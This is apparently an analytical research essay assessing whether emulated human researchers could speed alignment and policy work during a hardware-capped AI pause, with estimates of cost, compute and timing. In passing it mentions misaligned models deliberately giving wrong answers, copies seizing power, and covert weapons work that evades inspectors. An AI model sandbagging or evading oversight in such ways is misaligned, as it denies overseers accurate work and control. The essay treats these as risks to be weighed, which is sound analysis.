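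Experiments on AI models are a bigger problem, because they need the same chips that the cap restricts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI research needs that much experimenting even at a company with thousands of living staff to think about the results, adding emulated researchers might not help much without more chips.

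How much research an emulation-year yields depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this in two ways and gets opposite answers. In its baseline model, thinking and computing are strong substitutes, so a lab with more thinkers could get by with fewer experiments. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, thinking and computing become strong complements, and extra thinkers achieve almost nothing unless computing grows too. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

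The Forethought model falls between these two. In it, progress is proportional to the square root of thinking multiplied by the square root of computing for experiments, and the exponent of 0.6 applies to the number of thinkers. If computing for experiments is fixed, forty copies running at real time would make progress only 3.0 times as fast as one. Thirty times as many researchers, each thinking thirty times as fast, would do 900 times as much thinking but speed up progress by only a factor of 15. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same case estimated that AI progress overall would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5.

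The same model gives a rough estimate of how a project should divide its hardware between emulations and experiments. If the project has 4 million H100s, a tenth of the world stock, and runs its emulations at real-time speed, the best split is 37.5% for emulations and 62.5% for experiments. It would then run 15 researchers, instead of the 40 it could run with all the hardware. The exact split depends on guessed exponents, but a project that intends to do experimental work should clearly not use all its chips for emulations.

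Alignment researchers could still do a good deal under a cap by studying the internal workings of existing models, which takes far less computing than training new ones. But a treaty might ban the experiments that would show whether a method works on stronger systems, so some of the most important results might have to wait until the pause ended.

Policy work depends on people who think at ordinary speed. An emulation could draft a treaty in a few days, but governments would still take months to argue over it, and voters would need time to form a view. A faster team could prepare more alternatives and anticipate more objections, which might improve the final text without getting it finished much sooner.

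Economists see the same limit in other kinds of automation. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Emulated researchers could take over those decisions, which would make them more useful than faster calculators, but experiments and living people would then hold up the work.

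### What copying adds

So far, a copy has counted as an ordinary researcher in the model. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes several ways copies could be much more productive.

A project can train an emulated researcher once and then copy it. If an emulation takes six months to learn a new branch of mathematics, the project uses half an emulation-year and can then start forty copies that all know it. Forty living researchers learning at the same rate would need twenty researcher-years in total. The project would also never have to recruit, although if the hardware were already full, it would have to stop one copy before starting another.

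The project could also save an emulation when it is rested and concentrating well. Whenever a short task came up, the project would start a copy from that state, let it do the task and then delete it. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* calls such short-lived copies spurs. Shulman thinks the method might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. That seems plausible, since a full-time job fills only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year and people do good work in only some of those.

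The gain would be smaller for alignment theory. A project can save a new state after the researcher has learned the background to a problem, then use copies for short subtasks such as checking a lemma or looking for a counterexample. But someone also has to think about the problem for months and change their mind, and a copy that always restarts from the same saved state can't do that.

Deletion may be a serious obstacle too. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. A researcher who takes the second view might refuse to be a spur, or agree before the scan and regret it afterwards. Salamon also acknowledges that moral objections might prevent a project from repeatedly restarting and testing people.

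Another of Shulman's ideas is to teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best ones and delete the others. A capped stock rules this out, because on the central estimate all the AI hardware in the world would run only 400 copies.

The choice of person could matter more. If one researcher is five times as productive as a typical colleague, each copy would be too. But current scanning methods work only on a dead brain, so the project would have to choose among people who had recently died or who were willing to give up their biological lives. The best alignment researcher might well be in neither group, and would be hard to identify in a field with so few settled results.

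Copies should find it easier to cooperate. They start with the same loyalties and don't need to compete for credit, and Shulman suggests that a project could test one saved state exhaustively before making many copies of it. This would save a lot of the effort organisations spend on supervision and bargaining. It would do less to prevent duplicated work, since the AI agents that submitted the same code had no conflict of interest.

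### What copying costs

Copies share their blind spots. If a reviewer misses a serious flaw in a proof 20% of the time, two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would both miss it 4% of the time. But copies that always make the same mistakes would all miss it 20% of the time, whether there are two of them or forty. This is bad for safety research, because a single unnoticed error may be enough to make a method fail.

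Copies of the same researcher may also all overlook the same promising idea. Erdil and colleagues show that the chess program Stockfish improved through many small steps and one large jump in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks. More copies of a programmer who had never taken neural networks seriously might have made only the small improvements.

AI use may already be having a milder effect of this kind on science. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers, but that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63% and reduces engagement between scientists by 22%. Those scientists are different people, so forty copies of one person could narrow a field much further.

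The obvious remedy is to scan several people who disagree with each other. Eight copies each of five researchers would probably achieve more than forty copies of one. But each additional person needs a separate scan, fitted model and round of tests, and copies of different people would trust each other less readily than copies of the same person.

Faster emulations would be more isolated. At five times real time, a week's wait for a living colleague to comment on a draft would feel like five weeks. Family and friends would seem just as slow. A few copies of oneself may be poor company over several years, and nobody knows how a person would cope.

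Long subjective periods also give people time to change. Over a ten-year pause at five times real time, someone scanned at 45 would live through fifty years and end with 95 years of experience. That person might become wiser or more rigid, or lose interest in what the living want. Shulman proposes returning copies to a saved state before their values drift. This could work well for a guard or an inspector, but a researcher would lose everything learned since the save. The project would have to choose between restoring the values it had tested and keeping the researcher's new knowledge.

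An emulation with a faithful brain model would still need sleep, and probably holidays. The project could skip the night by resetting the emulation to an earlier, rested state, but it would then lose what it had learned that day.

Faulty plasticity would do the most damage. A researcher who could form no new memories would be useful only for short tasks, however many emulation-years the project had. If learning were slower than normal, the loss would be harder to notice but might still halve the team's output.

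### Two cells in effective researcher-years

An effective researcher-year is the progress one healthy researcher, working alone at ordinary speed, would make in a year. The table converts two cells from the central row of the main table to this unit. One per cent of the world stock supplies 4 emulation-years per calendar year, and ten per cent supplies 40.

The conversions use k = 0.5, with results for k = 0.2 and k = 0.75 in brackets. They assume that the hardware an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed, that emulations keep their chips while they wait, and that experiments use chips from outside the stock. They leave out the gains from spurs and the losses from shared blind spots because nobody has a usable estimate of either. In the fast rows, the smaller stock runs one copy at four times real time, so k makes no difference, and the larger stock runs eight copies at five times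 real time.

| Effective researcher-years per calendar year | 1% of world stock | 10% of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| All copies at real time, any kind of work | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 6.3 (2.1–16) |
| Fewer, faster copies: theory | 3.5 | 12 (6.3–20) |
| Fewer, faster copies: experiments on AI models | 1.6 | 4.7 (2.5–7.9) |
| Fewer, faster copies: policy | 1.2 | 3.4 (1.8–5.7) |

A project should run its emulations as fast as it can when they are doing theoretical research. It does better running more copies at real-time speed for policy research, unless it can let others use the chips of emulations that are waiting.

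The totals for a whole pause shrink in the same way. Over a ten-year pause, the larger stock yields 71 emulation-years after accounting for chip failures, a five-year delay, downtime and testing. That averages about 14 researchers running at real time over the last five years, and converts to a total of about 19 effective researcher-years. The smaller stock's 2.6 emulation-years shrink little when converted, because that stock could rarely run more than one copy at once.

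## Whether the output would decide anything

Emulated researchers are decisive if, compared with the best other use of the same resources, they change whether the pause reaches its goal before it ends. On the central estimates, 10 per cent of the world's AI hardware yields about 12 effective researcher-years of alignment theory per calendar year, or 3.4 of policy work. One per cent yields 3.5 of alignment theory or 1.2 of policy work.

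Four questions help to judge these numbers: how the output compares with the work of living researchers, what else the money would buy, what else the chips could do, and whether the results would arrive before the pause failed. People also disagree about whether a copied person is trustworthy, whether any amount of ordinary human thinking would be enough, and whether the attempt would do more harm than good.

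### Scale

By one count from September 2025, organisations doing technical AI safety research had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff, and those doing policy, governance and advocacy had about 490. The technical group was growing by about 21% a year. The count misses many academics and includes some people who mostly work on other things, so it is only rough.

Forty emulations running at real time would add about 6% to the technical group. At its recent growth rate, the field adds that many living people in less than four months. Over a ten-year pause, failures, delays and testing would leave 71 emulation-years of work, about 1% of the 6,200 years that living researchers would contribute even if the field stopped growing.

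The gap is smaller when measured in effective researcher-years, because living researchers also duplicate each other's work. At k = 0.5, 620 people produce about 25 effective researcher-years a year, twice what the emulations would produce on theory. But most of those people run experiments on current AI models. The same headcount includes only about a dozen people at organisations devoted to alignment theory, who would produce about 3.5. Emulations could therefore make a large difference to this small part of the field.

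A government could get the same output by hiring living theorists, if there were enough good ones. The number needed depends heavily on the duplication penalty. Matching eight emulations that run at five times real time would take about 54 theorists at k = 0.75, 140 at k = 0.5 and 10,000 at k = 0.2. The case for emulations is therefore strongest when adding people raises output very little.

Emulations do worse on policy. At k = 0.5, the 490 people already in the field produce about 22 effective researcher-years a year, more than six times the emulations' 3.4. A pause that major governments had agreed to would also bring in thousands of officials and diplomats.

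### Price

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong memo behind several of the earlier estimates, prices an H100 at $2 an hour. At that price, one emulation on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A senior expert costs about $200 an hour. The memo assumes that an emulation does one to five hours of work per calendar hour, so it estimates that an hour of the emulation's work costs 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the expert's.

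That range is too low for three reasons. The figure of 40 relies on 20,000 chips running an emulation at five times real time, but they could probably only just run it in real time. The central chip count is also five times higher. And the project pays for the chips around the clock, while a year of an expert's work is about 2,000 hours and costs $400,000.

| H100s per emulation | Cost per hour | Cost per year | Premium over an expert, per hour | Premium, per year of work |
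|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $175 million | 100 times | 440 times |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million | 200 times | 880 times |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $1.75 billion | 1,000 times | 4,400 times |
| 400,000 | $800,000 | $7 billion | 4,000 times | 17,500 times |

A project could almost halve the figures in the last column by saving each emulation to storage during its free time and running another on the same chips. It would still have to run each emulation during sleep.

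On the central count, one emulation would cost about four times as much as paying all 1,110 people in the 2025 count an expert's rate. Forty would cost $70 billion a year. There are also upfront costs. According to the memo, a scan would cost about $4 billion, using faster microscopes than researchers have now. Experiments to find the rules of learning would cost around $100 million if a million measurements are enough, and $5 billion to $10 billion if a hundred million are needed.

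Money might not be the constraint, though. The price of $2 an hour reflects what people will pay to use the chips for AI. If a treaty forbade that use, the chips would sit idle unless they ran emulations, so running emulations on them would cost only electricity and upkeep. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip and an illustrative ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 100,000 chips use $114 million of electricity a year, a fifteenth of their rental price. A halt to chip production that left existing AI models running could instead raise the rental price, because demand would continue while the supply of chips shrank.

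Governments that saw the pause as a matter of survival could also afford the full price. They would still do better to hire living people where suitable ones exist. Hiring 10,000 alignment theorists would cost only $4 billion a year, but nobody could find that many good ones.

### Rival uses of the chips

By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If future models need 100 chips or more, that falls to about 200. If an emulation needs 100,000 chips, the figures are 6,250 to 12,500 copies, or about 1,000 of the larger models. A frontier model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour.

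Thousands of copies of one model would duplicate much of each other's work. At k = 0.5, 10,000 copies produce 100 times as much as one, so together they match a single emulated researcher if each copy alone is worth at least 1% of a researcher. At k = 0.2, each has to be worth about 16%. By the end of 2026, AI models had solved long-standing mathematical problems and were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. They easily pass both thresholds in fields where people or computers can check the answers. Much of alignment theory is harder to check, and a misaligned model may give wrong answers on purpose.

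The comparison therefore depends on whether the cap lets existing models stay in use. A ceiling on training runs or a halt to chip production would, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would also preserve current AI applications that are safe. If a project may use strong existing models for alignment research, it should probably give them nearly all of its chips and keep any emulations for judgements that people won't leave to a model.

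A cap would take away some of the models' advantages over time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI researchers could get better at choosing what to work on much faster than people. But under a strict ban on training, developers could no longer retrain the models. An emulation with working plasticity would keep learning, so after several years it might be better than the frozen ones at questions nobody had thought of when the models were trained.

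A stricter treaty might shut down the strongest models as too dangerous to run. Emulations would then have few rivals, but they would also arrive much later, because building them needs the same kind of AI. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the traced wiring in one sample of human cortex. By the memo's calculation, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate, or a year's work for 150 million people. Strong AI would outclass emulations, but banning it might leave them unfinished, so the proposal works best if the treaty allows AI that can trace neurons but not AI that can do alignment research.

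### Time

The memo's author thinks that a human emulation would take at least six months with help from superintelligent AI, and more realistically over a year. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments on learning. After those experiments, the project would have to scan and emulate a mouse and check its behaviour before preparing and scanning a human brain.

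Without help from AI, developing emulation would take far longer. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, put the first human emulation in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, and said it could take 20 to 50 years longer. If chip production halted at the end of 2026 and 10% of chips failed each year, a project that started with 4 million chips would have about 490,000 left after twenty years, enough for only four emulations. The five-year delay in the earlier totals therefore assumes a lot of help from AI.

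A pause may also end early. The memo models this as a constant chance of collapse each month, which makes it easy to calculate how likely a pause is to last.

| Average length of such a pause | Chance that it lasts 5 years | Chance that it lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 19% | 4% |
| 5 years | 37% | 14% |
| 10 years | 61% | 37% |
| 20 years | 78% | 61% |

The memo uses this model to assess whether it is worth paying for emulation research in advance. Earlier arrival makes little difference if the pause is very stable, because emulations arrive in time anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it collapses before they are ready. It helps most when the average length of the pause equals the time it takes to build an emulation. Even then, $100 million might save 0.3 months, which would raise the chance of arriving in time by less than one percentage point.

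Emulated researchers are supposed to make up for a late start by thinking faster, because hiring more people doesn't give any one person more time to think. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* discusses alignment researcher Nate Soares's worry that the biggest bottlenecks in alignment theory need one person to think for several years in a row. His examples from other fields are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The post is a call for ways to split such work among many people. If someone found a way, living researchers could use it too, and emulations would lose their main advantage.

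But a living researcher can start on the first day of the pause. In a pause of P years, an emulation that is ready after R years and runs at s times real time gets s × (P − R) years to think. This exceeds the living researcher's P years only if

s > P ÷ (P − R)

If the pause lasts ten years and emulations are ready after five, an emulation must run at more than twice real time to get more working time than a living researcher, who has all ten years. At the central speed of real time, it gets five years. At five times real time it gets 25, which could matter a great deal for a problem that takes one person twenty years. If emulations aren't ready until year eight, one running at five times real time gets ten years, the same as the living researcher.

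### Whether a copy is more trustworthy than an AI

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay that proposes copying a person by closely imitating them, argues that the copy would normally stay loyal to the original. The copy would care about the same family and friends and want to finish the same projects. The author thinks a typical emulation would care about its original at least a little, and that for some people the match could be nearly perfect.

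The essay also describes how the loyalty could fail. An emulation might turn on its original if it had to work constantly for no reward. It could go insane after running ten thousand times faster than everything around it. Over a long period it would drift away from the original unless it kept studying them, but current scanning methods would leave no living original to study.

The memo's author doubts that a copy would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and they will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing the model. Drugs and small genetic differences change how people think, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would live in circumstances that no human has faced.

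The point about visibility is weaker than it sounds, because an emulation is also a program and its operators could record every spike. They might not understand the recordings, but much of what happens inside language models is also unexplained. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant adds that human minds usually go wrong in ways that people recognise.

The point about faulty learning is stronger, because it undermines the reason for trusting a copy. If a project has to train parts of the emulation to make up for biology it doesn't understand, those parts didn't come from the person. The emulation might keep the person's voice and memories but come to want different things. A copy of a well-known person probably deserves more trust than a strong AI with uncertain goals for short tasks soon after a careful scan, but it may not after several years of running on imperfect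 learning rules.

### Whether ordinary minds are enough

In a comment on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that faster alignment researchers would not be enough to win, although uploads could help by making themselves smarter. Another commenter replies that a community of ordinary researchers could probably solve alignment in a hundred years, if it can be solved. Yudkowsky guesses that they would instead choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and that everyone would die at the end of the hundred years.

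Other commenters question that guess. One asks whether it would still hold for only the most careful tenth of researchers, or for many copies of Yudkowsky alone. Another asks why anyone would have to build the AI after the hundred years if they still weren't sure. The second question matters for a pause, because a result of "we don't know yet" would be useful if governments then extended the pause.

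All of them are discussing far more research than a capped stock can supply. A century of work by 620 people is 62,000 researcher-years, while the larger stock provides 71 emulation-years over a ten-year pause. Someone who thinks a century of that work would be enough could still expect the emulations to fail. The plan works only if a few well-chosen emulated researchers succeed where a much larger field of living researchers has not.

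David Dalrymple, whose plan the dialogue discusses, doesn't think uploads would save the world even if they could learn normally. Dalrymple says copies that can't form memories might be enough if large problems can be broken into short pieces that different copies solve separately, but is very unsure whether problems can be divided this way.

In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the essay's author guesses that copies lasting only thirty seconds couldn't tell good work from bad well enough, and doubts that any arrangement of copies lasting two minutes, or even thirty minutes, could save the world in five years. With copies lasting five to ten hours it becomes faintly plausible, though it might take 100 to 10,000 times as much computing as having people do the work normally. A month would probably be enough. Even a 100-fold loss would reduce forty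 emulations to less than half of one normal researcher, so on a capped stock of hardware the copies would need working long-term memory.

Uploads could change these numbers by making themselves smarter, which the essay's author sees as the main way emulation could help. But an upload whose mind has changed a great deal is no longer the person people decided to trust. Salamon warned that brains could quickly become inhuman once people started editing them.

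### Whether the research would do harm

The same essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful but objects to the research needed to get there, because a project would first produce partial brain emulations. These reproduce some of what makes human brains powerful but not a whole person, and could be as small as an accurate long-term model of one neuron. AI developers could add machine learning to them and scale them up, without keeping anything that made the original human or kind. The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

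One commenter argues that a brain's wiring diagram would help alignment more than AI capabilities. In the commenter's view, the diagram is a snapshot that shows little about how the cortex learns, and neuroscientists already know a great deal about the cortex. But it could help them find the small groups of cells behind drives such as compassion, which they currently study a few at a time. The author partly agrees about mapping on its own, but says a project that aims at a working emulation must also find out how neurons learn, which the author considers dangerous.

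Another commenter thinks the objection hardly matters, because if governments ban AI research, nobody will be allowed to exploit the partial emulations, and if they don't, AI companies will build superintelligence anyway. The author answers that a ban is hard to enforce against theoretical work that needs few chips, so emulation research could gradually weaken the pause without being noticed. The author adds that if an emulated human could do something decisive that AI can't, the project must have put that ability into a computer some time before it finished.

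The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research before AGI would bring AI forward by about a day, largely because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. This offers some reassurance about small grants, but it is much weaker evidence about a project that spends billions and nearly succeeds, since no past research has come close to a working emulated brain.

This objection is more serious during a pause, because other routes to stronger AI are closed. Caps on hardware offer some protection, but perhaps not enough. If the brain's abilities need only 10^15 operations a second, as Carlsmith thought more likely than not, an efficient program based on the brain's methods could run on about 15 H100s. Inspectors would struggle to find so few. A project would have to keep its models of learning as secret as a weapons design, but outside scientists would need to see them to check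 that the emulations were sound.

### Alignment work and policy work

The output is most likely to matter in alignment theory, but living people would still have to be persuaded that the results are right. If a copy spends 25 years of its own time on a theory, its colleagues outside have had five years to follow it, and they may need several more to check it before anyone relies on it. A correct result could still come too late if it arrives in the last year of the pause. The project would probably have to stop new work well before the pause ends and have the copies explain what they had found.

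One proposed use would need only a single emulation, which researchers could study as a working example of human values, applying what they learned to AI. According to the memo, this would probably add little, because researchers can interview living humans and language models already contain a detailed picture of human morality. Long before anyone finished an emulation, neuroscientists might also explain how the brain forms values.

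Policy work has less to gain. Another commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* points out that a completely effective safety strategy already exists, which is not to build strong AGI. Governments haven't adopted it, so they may not adopt whatever the uploads came up with either. This objection is weaker during a pause, because governments have already agreed to something difficult. But the hard part would then be getting rivals to accept an arrangement, however well it was drafted. A copied adviser would have no vote or office, and living advisers with AI tools could provide most of the same analysis.

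### Who would choose and control the copies

The argument for trusting a copy depends on who was copied. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* rejects the idea of "human values" in general and predicts that a copy would share only the values of its original. Choosing whom to scan would then mean choosing whose values guide the research. If the United States and China shared the project, neither would readily accept a team copied entirely from the other's citizens.

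There might be few people to choose from. A sceptic in the davidad discussion expects few people to volunteer for a scan that kills them, and thinks some of them could be dangerous fanatics. Others reply that sane people have joined expeditions with terrible death rates, and that people about to die anyway might volunteer. Both points are probably right, but the volunteers may not be good at alignment research.

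Whoever controls the chips can stop a copy, restart it or return it to an earlier state. Salamon noted that a totalitarian government could use this to keep people's goals fixed, and that copies of a single person might form a clan and seize power. Forty copies on supervised hardware would find it difficult to seize power. The greater danger is that the host government could secretly ask the copies for weapons designs or military plans, and inspectors would find it hard to tell this work from alignment research.

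The controls that would make a project safer could also be cruel to the emulated researchers. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. An emulated person would have an unusually good claim to moral consideration. If operators reset a researcher whose opinions have started to change, they may be preventing dangerous drift, or silencing someone who has found a flaw in the project. They could reduce this risk by giving several governments a veto over any reset or deletion and giving each copy a private way to reach an outside advocate, though both measures would slow the project.

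### When the output would matter

The memo describes a global moratorium as the best case for emulations and still gives only a 10% chance that they would be useful in principle. That figure is a judgement, not a calculation, but the four tests also suggest that most pauses would gain little from emulations. A project would need to meet every condition in the second column of the table below to be decisive. One entry from the last column would usually make its output negligible.

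| | Decisive | Helpful | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Theory that one person must think through for many years | Alignment problems that living teams also work on | Most policy work |
| Hardware | At least 10% of the world stock | 1% to 10% | One reserved site |
| Speed | About five times real time | Real time or a little faster | Well below real time |
| Learning | Copies learn normally for years | Copies stay reliable for months | Copies can't form lasting memories |
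| Existing AI models | Unable to do this work, or too untrustworthy to use | Useful, but only under close checking | Allowed, capable and trusted |
| Ready for work | In the first half of the pause | Soon after the middle | Near the end, or after it |
| Use of the results | Living experts can check them in time, and governments act on them | They speed up living researchers | Nobody can check them, or nobody acts on them |
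| Side effects | Partial emulations stay secret | Small leaks that don't help AI much | Leaks that end the pause early, which would make the project harmful |
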